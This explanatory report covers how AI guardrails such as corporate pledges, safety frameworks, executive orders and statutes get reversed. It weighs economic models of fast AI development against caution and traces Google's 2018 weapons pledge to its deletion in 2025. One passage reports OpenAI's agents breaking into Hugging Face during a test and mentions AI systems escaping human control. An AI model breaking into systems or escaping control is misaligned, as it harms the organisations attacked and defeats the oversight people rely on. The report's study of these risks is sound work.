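# How quickly AI guardrails can be reversed: company pledges, government rules and the pressure of fast development

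## What counts as an AI guardrail and as its reversal

An AI guardrail is a stated limit on what the people who build, release, sell or use artificial intelligence may do. Companies set guardrails for themselves and their customers, and governments set them for companies and their own agencies. They range from a single sentence on a website, such as Google's 2018 pledge against AI weapons, to a law passed by a legislature. Many newer guardrails concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because of fears that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could carry out cyberattacks without human supervision. Engineers also use the word "guardrail" for the software filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions. In policy, the guardrail is the promise or legal duty to keep such a filter running.

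Several well-known guardrails lasted only a few years before the companies or governments that made them removed, weakened or postponed them. A reversal is any change that takes away a guardrail's force, whether or not the change was justified. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, Wildeford acknowledges that Google may have had good reason to drop its pledge, in which case the freedom to change course was an advantage. That freedom depends mostly on the guardrail's legal form.

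### Six legal forms

The loosest form of guardrail is a principle on a company's web page. It is a voluntary commitment, which the company announces but no law obliges it to keep. The company can rewrite the page at any time without warning, and Wildeford expects "minimal immediate repercussions" when it does. Outsiders can rarely sue over the deletion itself, but they may have a case over what the company does next. In a negligence suit, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care and looks at what comparable companies do, so a practice that began as voluntary promises can become the standard for the whole industry. State consumer law is another possible basis for a suit. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.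 The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he relied on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. The allegations are untested, and they concern OpenAI's conduct more than any change to its promises.

A safety framework is a document in which a company commits to safeguards for named dangerous capabilities of its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the eighth in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the versions, with marked-up comparisons for several of them, but the company itself decides whether to change the text.

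For the largest developers, this form is no longer purely voluntary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in over $500 million a year to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define "material modification", which leaves the company some room to decide which edits need explaining. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*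 (2026).

An AI company's sales contracts can include use restrictions, which are rules on what customers, including governments, may do with a model. Neither side can change these restrictions alone, and either can sue the other for breach. Third parties usually have no say and may never see the text. The restrictions end with the contract, so a customer who dislikes one can press for its removal at renewal. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so the two parties could override part of a state law by agreement.

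An executive order, such as the 2023 AI safety order (Executive Order 14110), is a written directive from the US President, usually to federal agencies. It has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the President. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal guide for Congress, describes few obstacles to changing one. An order stays in force after the President who issued it leaves office, but any President can revoke it with a new order, "without delay" and without consulting Congress. The White House budget office and the Justice Department normally review drafts, but a President faces no legal consequence for skipping this step. Opponents cannot challenge the President's action directly under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how federal agencies make decisions, but they can sue over what agencies do to carry out the order.

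Congress can revoke an executive order that rests on powers it delegated, refuse to fund it, or copy its terms into a statute, which a President cannot undo by order alone. It seldom intervenes. A 2006 study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. As a result, a policy can switch back and forth as Presidents change. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice that employees need not join a union. President Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, President George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and President Obama revoked it again in January 2009.

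An agency rule, or regulation, is a binding requirement that a government agency makes using powers granted by the legislature. A US agency normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comments. It then answers the significant comments, publishes a final text and waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. An agency must follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to create one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). A current AI example is the interim rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 to close a loophole. Chinese developers had used the loophole to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

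The exceptions to this procedure somewhat favour removing rules. Bowers and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* that the 30-day wait does not apply when an agency lifts a restriction, so a repeal can take effect on the day it is published. An agency can also skip the comment round for "good cause", and it needs none for interpretive rules and policy statements, which set out its views without binding anyone. But people affected by a repeal can sue the agency, which must then give good reasons for the new policy, address any earlier factual findings that contradict it, and consider those who relied on the old rule. Congress can also overturn a rule through a fast-track procedure.

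A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and only a later statute can amend or repeal it. Passing one can take months. According to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a senator introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the Senate passed it on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and it became law on 29 September. To repeal it, both houses would have to pass another bill. Opponents could also ask a court to strike it down or seek federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

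The type of federal instrument used to try to override state AI laws matters a good deal. In the year to November 2026, the main attempts were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, has objected to each, arguing that the administration lacks the power to preempt state law. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the leading House bill, has proposed "floor" preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in place.

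### Five kinds of reversal

The forms describe who can act on a guardrail. Those actors can change it in different ways, and they do not always choose the most direct one. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The author removes the guardrail, in whole or in part. | A company deletes "We will not sell our models to armies" from its website. |
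| Dilution | A rewrite keeps the document but turns a firm duty into a goal or a matter of discretion. | "We will test every model before release" becomes "We aim to test our models". |
| Postponement | The date on which a duty begins moves back. | A parliament shifts the start of compulsory testing from 2027 to 2029. |
| Non-enforcement | The text stays, but the body responsible for applying it stops doing so. | A regulator shelves every complaint about untested models. |
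| Reinterpretation | The text stays, but its author reads it to cover less. | A company that forbids "surveillance" decides that tracking shoppers' faces is "analytics". |

Even postponing a rule can count as reversing it in US courts. When the Environmental Protection Agency suspended for 90 days a rule on methane and other emissions from the oil and gas industry, a federal appeals court held that the delay was equivalent to amending or revoking the rule, and therefore open to challenge. Bowers and Sheffner explain that, under the reasoning in such cases, an agency could otherwise get rid of a rule by delaying it indefinitely, without ever having to defend its repeal.

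Courts can also reject a government's reinterpretation of its own rules, whereas a company that reinterprets its own principles faces no comparable test. After President Trump issued an order against "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, his attorney general wrote a memorandum that arguably narrowed the order. Richards recounts that the court refused to defer to the memorandum, partly because it did not fit the order's text and partly because it looked like a response to the lawsuit over the order.

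Some edits are hard to classify. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to cover certain insiders, including what it called sophisticated ones. The company described this as a minor revision. By the definitions above it is a partial repeal, because it removed the duty to guard against those people and left the rest of the standard in place. It would take a security specialist to judge how much protection was lost. Other revisions in the same log add oversight. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. A long list of revisions is therefore weak evidence of erosion unless someone has checked what they changed.

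### Five measures for comparing cases

Time in force is the period from the day a guardrail takes effect to the day of its reversal. The union-notice order of 1992 was in force for just under ten months. If legislators rewrite a statute before it takes effect, its time in force is zero, however long ago it was passed.

The time from proposal to reversal starts when someone first publicly proposes the change and ends when it takes effect. This is how long opponents have to organise. They may have no time if the guardrail is a web page or an executive order, but they usually have months if it is a statute.

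Notice given, a narrower measure, is the time between the announcement of a final decision and the date it takes effect, which is how long people who relied on the guardrail have to adapt. Notice is negative when a change takes effect before it is announced. For example, a company that changes its framework on 1 March and publishes the new text on 31 March has met the 30-day deadline in SB 53, but the public learns of the change 30 days after it took effect.

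The harm to the party that reversed includes fines, lawsuits, lost customers, departing staff and damage to reputation. It is the hardest of the five to measure and probably the most important, because a promise is credible when breaking it would do the party more harm than keeping it. Legal penalties may be a small part. For a company at the $500 million threshold in SB 53, the maximum fine for one violation equals 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies. A company that openly rewrites its framework before changing its behavior has not broken the framework. As Wildeford stresses, the damage to reputation depends on whether anyone is watching.

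The last measure of a reversal is which duties, institutions and working habits remain afterwards. Bowers and Sheffner describe two repeals that differ in this respect. In 2019 two federal agencies repealed a 2015 definition of the waters under federal protection and restored the earlier regulations. In 2017 the Department of Agriculture withdrew a new paragraph from its livestock regulations and did not replace it.

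### Text, conduct and consequences

All five measures need a date of reversal, and often there are two candidates, because a text and the conduct it governs can change years apart. The conduct may change first, since a company has little reason to draw attention to a promise by editing it while a generous reading of it still allows what the company is doing. Wildeford sees this in Google's case: a cloud contract with Israel in 2021 suggested a turn towards national security work, but the company removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance only in 2025. Anthropic's review of its first year under its framework gives a much smaller example. The company had finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The next version of the policy, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic justified as a way to avoid rushed, lower-quality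 testing.

A guardrail's text can also be revoked before the practice it required ends. When President Obama revoked two of his predecessor's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he had to tell agencies separately to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies they had built on them, as Richards notes. Until an agency does so, its staff may go on working much as before. A company that deletes a testing duty may likewise keep testing, out of habit or because customers expect it. Changes to the text are easier to date than changes in practice, so they are the better basis for measuring how long a guardrail was in force. Used alone, however, those dates can make a guardrail look stronger than it was, or its loss look more sudden.

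A President can restore a revoked order in a day, and a company can put a deleted sentence back on its website, but restoring a guardrail does not undo what happened while it was gone. The clearest case is a model whose developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then copy the file and run it on their own machines, and a later rule against publication does not retrieve the copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can shut off access, although it cannot undo what users have already done with the model.

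How much a temporary gap matters depends on what the guardrail was meant to prevent. If a reporting duty lapses for a year, the company can often compile the missing reports later. Many older safety rules came after a disaster. The 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, for example, killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Wildeford doubts that AI policy can rely on learning from disasters in this way, because a sufficiently powerful system might fail globally and without visible warning signs like the cracks that appear before a dam fails.

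## What faster AI development gains and what it risks

Keeping a guardrail usually takes time. While a company spends a month testing a model, its customers go without it and a competitor may release its own. The company loses revenue right away, while the harm that testing might prevent is uncertain, could come years later, and would fall mostly on people outside the company. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model (*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, 2023), each firm counts only part of the damage its use of AI could do, so it adopts the technology too early. Governments face similar pressure when they fear that another country will not wait, and the same fear is behind the argument over chip exports to China. Whether guardrails should be loosened depends on how much speed is worth and how much danger it adds.

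### Measured gains in software and science

Software is the best-documented case. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. Microsoft usage records helped them identify when each developer first used one of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the adopter's own year were probably using AI privately.

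Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the batches of changes that developers save, by about 40%. The total gain reached 140% with agents working alongside the developer and 180% with independent agents. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions of a program, by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the need for people to review the code and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. At that value, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise final output by a limited amount.

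Users appear to have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study was observational, although adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. It also excludes software that companies write for internal use.

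Other estimates are lower. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to spot AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that the study found a productivity gain of 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. These estimates are lower partly because coding agents spread mostly after 2024.

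*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, did better on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. That could help a student or a small laboratory, but it is also a reason for caution because the tasks were relevant to biological weapons. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), some companies now limit how quickly the public can use AI agents that operate biological software. Much of the burden of that guardrail presumably falls on legitimate researchers.

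The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even AI close to human level is unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach large numbers of patients. But he thinks far more capable systems could eventually cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and most of his case for faster development depends on that possibility.

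### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

AI help with biological weapons is one of the few dangers that researchers have tested in a randomised experiment. The worry grew in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). A good score on written questions does not show that a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

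In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

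Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives decent evidence against a very large effect but little evidence either way about a modest one.

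The result applies to models from mid-2025, which newer and stronger ones have since replaced. Participants struggled partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Practical skill was another obstacle, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is an opinion about a future finding, but it shows how much repeating the experiment could change estimates of the risk.

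A model can also do harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Researchers can't run experiments on the largest dangers, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, so arguments about them rely on models of what a society should be willing to risk.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers the simplest of these models. Suppose that running a powerful AI for T years raises each person's consumption from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the annual growth rate. Each year also brings a risk d that the AI kills everyone, so the chance of surviving all T years is e^(−dT). Utility, u(c), measures how good life is at consumption level c, with death set at zero. Society should choose the T that makes the following as large as possible:

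e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI for one more year adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also puts everything life is worth, u(c), at risk with probability d. The best time to stop is when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss, that is, when d × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Rearranging gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

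Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each. As people grow richer, v rises because another purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Society should therefore run the AI until v reaches g/d, and then stop.

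With growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the stopping point is v = 10. How long it takes to get there depends on risk aversion, which describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. If today's consumption, c, is set at 1 and utility is logarithmic (a risk aversion of 1), v equals 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4 and people are 55 times richer. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 57% above today's level. That takes only 4.5 years, and the chance of survival is 96%.

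Jones says plainly that he made up the risk figures, and his result depends heavily on them. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to annual risk (g/d) falls to 5, below today's threshold of 6, and society should not start the AI at all. The highest annual risk worth taking is g/6, or about 1.7% when growth is 10%. But 10% is five times the long-run American growth rate, and nothing in the software evidence suggests a gain of that size across the economy. If AI brought growth of only 2%, the highest annual risk worth taking would be 0.33%.

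In a second model, Jones considers a single launch with a one-off risk of extinction. Growth is 2% a year without the AI and 10% with it, and the AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table compares the results of both models.

| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Chance of survival | Highest one-off risk worth taking, faster growth only | Highest one-off risk worth taking, faster growth and half the death rate |
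|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility; 1.01 in the one-off model) | 40 | 67% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 96% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 98% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone justifies little risk once risk aversion reaches 2. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable one-off risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling at that level of risk aversion. Longer lives can justify more risk because they directly offset the risk of death and their value does not shrink the way the value of extra consumption does. The case for speed is therefore much stronger if AI will cure diseases than if it will only make people richer.

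Jones leaves out the option of spending money or time to make AI safer, and he acknowledges that delay might be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden (2024) examines such pauses in *The AI Dilemma*, an extension of Jones's work for non-specialists. In a correction added in August 2025, Houlden reports that some pauses are worthwhile, a result that an error in the original code had hidden.

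### The value of waiting

Delay has another advantage when people expect to learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be better to put off an irreversible decision, even when acting now looks good on average. Someone who waits can still act later, and economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value".

A hypothetical company has a new AI system with a 20% chance of being harmful. If the company launches now and the system is safe, society gains 10. If the system is harmful, society loses 5 if the company can withdraw it and 60 if it can't. The company could instead wait for tests that will show whether the system is harmful. It would then launch a safe system late, for a gain of 5, or shelve a harmful one, for a gain of 0.

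| Choice | If safe (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a system that the company cannot withdraw | 10 | −60 | −4 |
| Launch a system that the company can withdraw | 10 | −5 | 7 |
| Wait for the tests | 5 | 0 | 4 |

At a 20% chance of harm, waiting is better than an irreversible launch, with an expected value of 4 against −4. If the company can withdraw the system, launching is better, with an expected value of 7 against 4. If p is the chance of harm, an irreversible launch is better than waiting only when 10(1 − p) − 60p is greater than 5(1 − p), which means p must be below 5/65, or 7.7%. If the company can withdraw the system, the loss from harm falls from 60 to 5 and the limit rises to 50%.

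So the same test results could justify offering a model through the company's own servers but rule out publishing its weights, because the company can't take them back once they are public. Delay is worthwhile in the example only because the tests might reveal something. If they would reveal nothing, the company would face the same gamble later for half the gain, and waiting would be worth nothing. When nobody uses the time to learn or fix something, a guardrail that delays a release reduces the gain from it and brings little benefit.

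Rules can also be hard to undo. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early and may lose the chance to govern the technology if they act too late. The value of keeping options open is therefore a reason to make guardrails somewhat flexible, as well as to be cautious in releasing models.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

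Acemoglu and Lensman apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning harmful uses across many sectors, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without one makes people a little more confident that none is coming. With the numbers used in the model, an initial 20% belief that a disaster lies ahead falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to 3% after 40.

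A sector should switch to a new technology once the immediate gain outweighs the risk of getting stuck with something harmful. The least dangerous sectors should therefore go first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. In the worked example, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

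*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Acemoglu and Lensman, gives two reasons for the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, so faster growth increases the potential damage. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay at the start loses only a small share of them. The result holds when potential damage is large, a condition the published version's abstract makes explicit. It also depends on people learning about the danger at the same pace however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early trials in a few sectors could be worthwhile if people learn mostly by using it.

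Companies left to themselves move faster than this. Suppose the company in the earlier example bears only a tenth of the irreversible loss, 6 instead of 60. Launching would then be worth 6.8 to it, compared with 4 for waiting, even though society would lose 4 on average from the launch. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of AI in proportion to the harm that firms ignore, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

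In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that in many scenarios, making companies liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance, but that the best approach depends on how large the harm could be. Liability works well when a court can still order compensation and the company can still pay it. It does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets, and it cannot help if nobody survives to sue.

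### The cost of delay

Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. A patient who refuses avoids the risk of dying in surgery but will still die of the disease.

His simplest calculation compares average life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

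A more realistic version lets the risk fall while researchers work on safety, so the question becomes how long to wait. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. These delays grow to 2.6 and 11.3 years if people also value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon disappears, and so does very slow progress because waiting achieves little.

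These delays may be too short. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate imply that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day among some 8.2 billion people is less than 0.8% a year, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left to live. Using the lower rate in a model of the same form lengthens the eight-month delay to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population would age during the wait, but it shows how much the result depends on treating a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old as equally likely to die next year.

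Bostrom favours moving quickly until the finished system exists, then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full use. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study that system directly. He also warns that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work towards less careful developers or secret military projects, or allow chips and algorithms to improve in the meantime, so that progress jumps when the pause ends.

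This calculation counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In a reply to a reader under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that this is the correct standpoint. In the paper, Bostrom notes that his earlier work counted future generations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because even a very long delay can be worthwhile for them if it makes extinction less likely. Haggstrom, who belongs to the group the calculation is supposed to favour, is not persuaded either. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the argument for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and mentions that, at 58, he is worried about surviving to 65.

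### What decides between speed and caution

The best argument for speed is that delay also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. If AI could prevent every death that now occurs, each year of delay would allow about 62 million deaths. The sick, the old and the poor would lose most, because they have the least time left or the most to gain from higher incomes. A company or country that stops alone may also achieve nothing if others carry on with less care.

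The main argument for caution is that some mistakes are permanent, while a delayed benefit keeps most of its value. Safeguards also tend to lag behind the technology, because researchers cannot fully test a system before it is built and lawmakers need months or years to respond to a new one. The biology trial shows this lag. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, a gap of six months, which is long given how quickly AI changes.

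The two sides could agree on every formula above and still disagree, because they put different numbers into them. On a simple count of existing lives, 62 million deaths are equivalent to a 0.76% chance of losing everyone. A year's delay is therefore worth it only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. People who think the risk is 20% and that safety research is going well will find a delay clearly worthwhile. People who think the risk is 1% will support a delay only if a single year's work could remove most of that risk.

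Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for caution, but Jones found an exception. Giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI brings no medical gains, but above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. Few people would accept that conclusion. Jones says this is likely because his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people feel that extinction is worse.

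The argument from rivals matters most for the history of company guardrails. It appears in Anthropic's case against pausing alone and in a clause on competitors in OpenAI's safety framework. In the earlier example of an irreversible launch with a 20% chance of harm, if a rival is about to launch a similar system whose harm would fall on everyone, waiting no longer prevents the loss of 60. The average result of waiting then drops from 4 to −8, which is worse than the −4 from launching. If both developers wait, however, the average result is still 4. A developer that counts the full harm would therefore wait if it trusted its rival to do the same, and a promise that both could rely on would be enough. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm would launch whatever its rival did, so a promise between such developers would need a penalty for breaking it. *A simple model of AGI deployment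 risk* likewise finds that actors who care only about their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

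## Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance, whether or not its competitors did the same. The promise stayed on the company's website for six years and eight months, until Google deleted it in a single edit. By then, its government business had been moving away from the promise for years.

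### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google took a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from military drones. Google's cloud division later called the contract "limited", described the task as low-resolution object identification and said the overall aim was to save lives. But the analysis fed into the military's targeting work, according to Fortune (2026), and many employees argued that AI should not be used in weapons.

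More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the project, Digital Trends reported at the time. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens of resignations, while the security company Sophos reported a dozen or more. At a staff meeting in early June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

Google did not cancel the contract, however. Its cloud division wrote that it "honors its contracts" and would complete this one. The Pentagon continued the programme without Google, and the software company Palantir now sells it, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

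### What the 2018 text excluded

On 7 June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for AI, which he called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Beneath them, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy":

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints.
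2. Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury.
3. Tools that collect or use information for surveillance, where that surveillance violates "internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Every item leaves room for judgement. The first requires Google to weigh benefits against risks. The second depends on the words "principal purpose" and "directly". It clearly covers a missile guidance system, but software that recognises objects in any video has many purposes, and an army could use it to find targets without that being its principal purpose. The phrase "or implementation" supports a broader reading, because it concerns how someone uses the technology. The third item applies only to surveillance that breaks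 international norms, which Google did not identify, and the fourth has the same problem. Google gave no outsider a role in deciding these questions.

Pichai said the pledge did not rule out other work with governments and armed forces. Google would continue to work with them on cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help them. The cloud division added productivity software to the list and warned that it could not control everything customers did with its technology.

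At first, Google interpreted the pledge more broadly than its wording required. Its cloud division announced that the company would "not support the use of AI for weaponized systems", without mentioning principal purposes. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), the principles also led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract later that year. Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and campaigned inside it against military contracts, so he gives one side's account.

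By May 2024, Google had added a sentence to the end of the list in its *AI Principles*: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

### Military work under the old text

Google kept the four exclusions while its government business grew. In 2021 it took on Project Nimbus. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* describes the project as a $1.2 billion agreement, shared with Amazon, to supply Israel with cloud infrastructure and AI. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the users include Israel's military and the country's top weapons manufacturers. Google has maintained that it did not intend the project for sensitive weapons or intelligence work.

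Even if Biddle is right about the users, Nimbus may not have breached the 2018 text. Injury is not the principal purpose of general-purpose cloud and AI tools, so Google could sell them to an army without breaking its promise. The narrow reading of the second exclusion had in effect replaced the broad reading of 2018.

Wired reported in November 2021 that Google was growing close to the Pentagon again. Senator Markey's office (2025) later cited the article in a letter to the company. Google went on to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for government cloud and AI contracts, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). It also sold cloud services to agencies within the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, and Turner says Google ignored a large petition about them.

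Employees kept objecting, but with less success than in 2018, probably in part because their target was larger. The Maven protesters had opposed a single small contract, which management could let expire. By the early 2020s, employees were objecting to part of a large cloud business. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, told Biddle that learning about Nimbus made her question her role at the company.

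### The edit of 4 February 2025

James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the new principles in Google's post *Responsible AI*. The first half of the post covers the company's annual report on responsible AI and an update to its safety framework. A later section, "Updating AI Principles", lists three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

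Google did not mention that it had removed the list of excluded applications, so readers could find out only by comparing the new page with the old one. It put a banner on Pichai's 2018 post saying that it had "made updates" and linking to the current version. The Washington Post and Wired reported the deletion the same day. Google gave no advance notice, so nobody outside the company had time to object.

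The table sets the old exclusions beside the nearest wording in the new version of Google's *AI Principles*.

| Subject | 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google would not design or deploy them. | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google ruled it out where it violated internationally accepted norms. | No mention, apart from a general aim of "promoting privacy and security" |
| International law and human rights | Google ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened them. | Google will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with them. |
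| Overall harm | Google would accept a material risk of harm only for substantially greater benefits. | Google will develop and deploy AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". |

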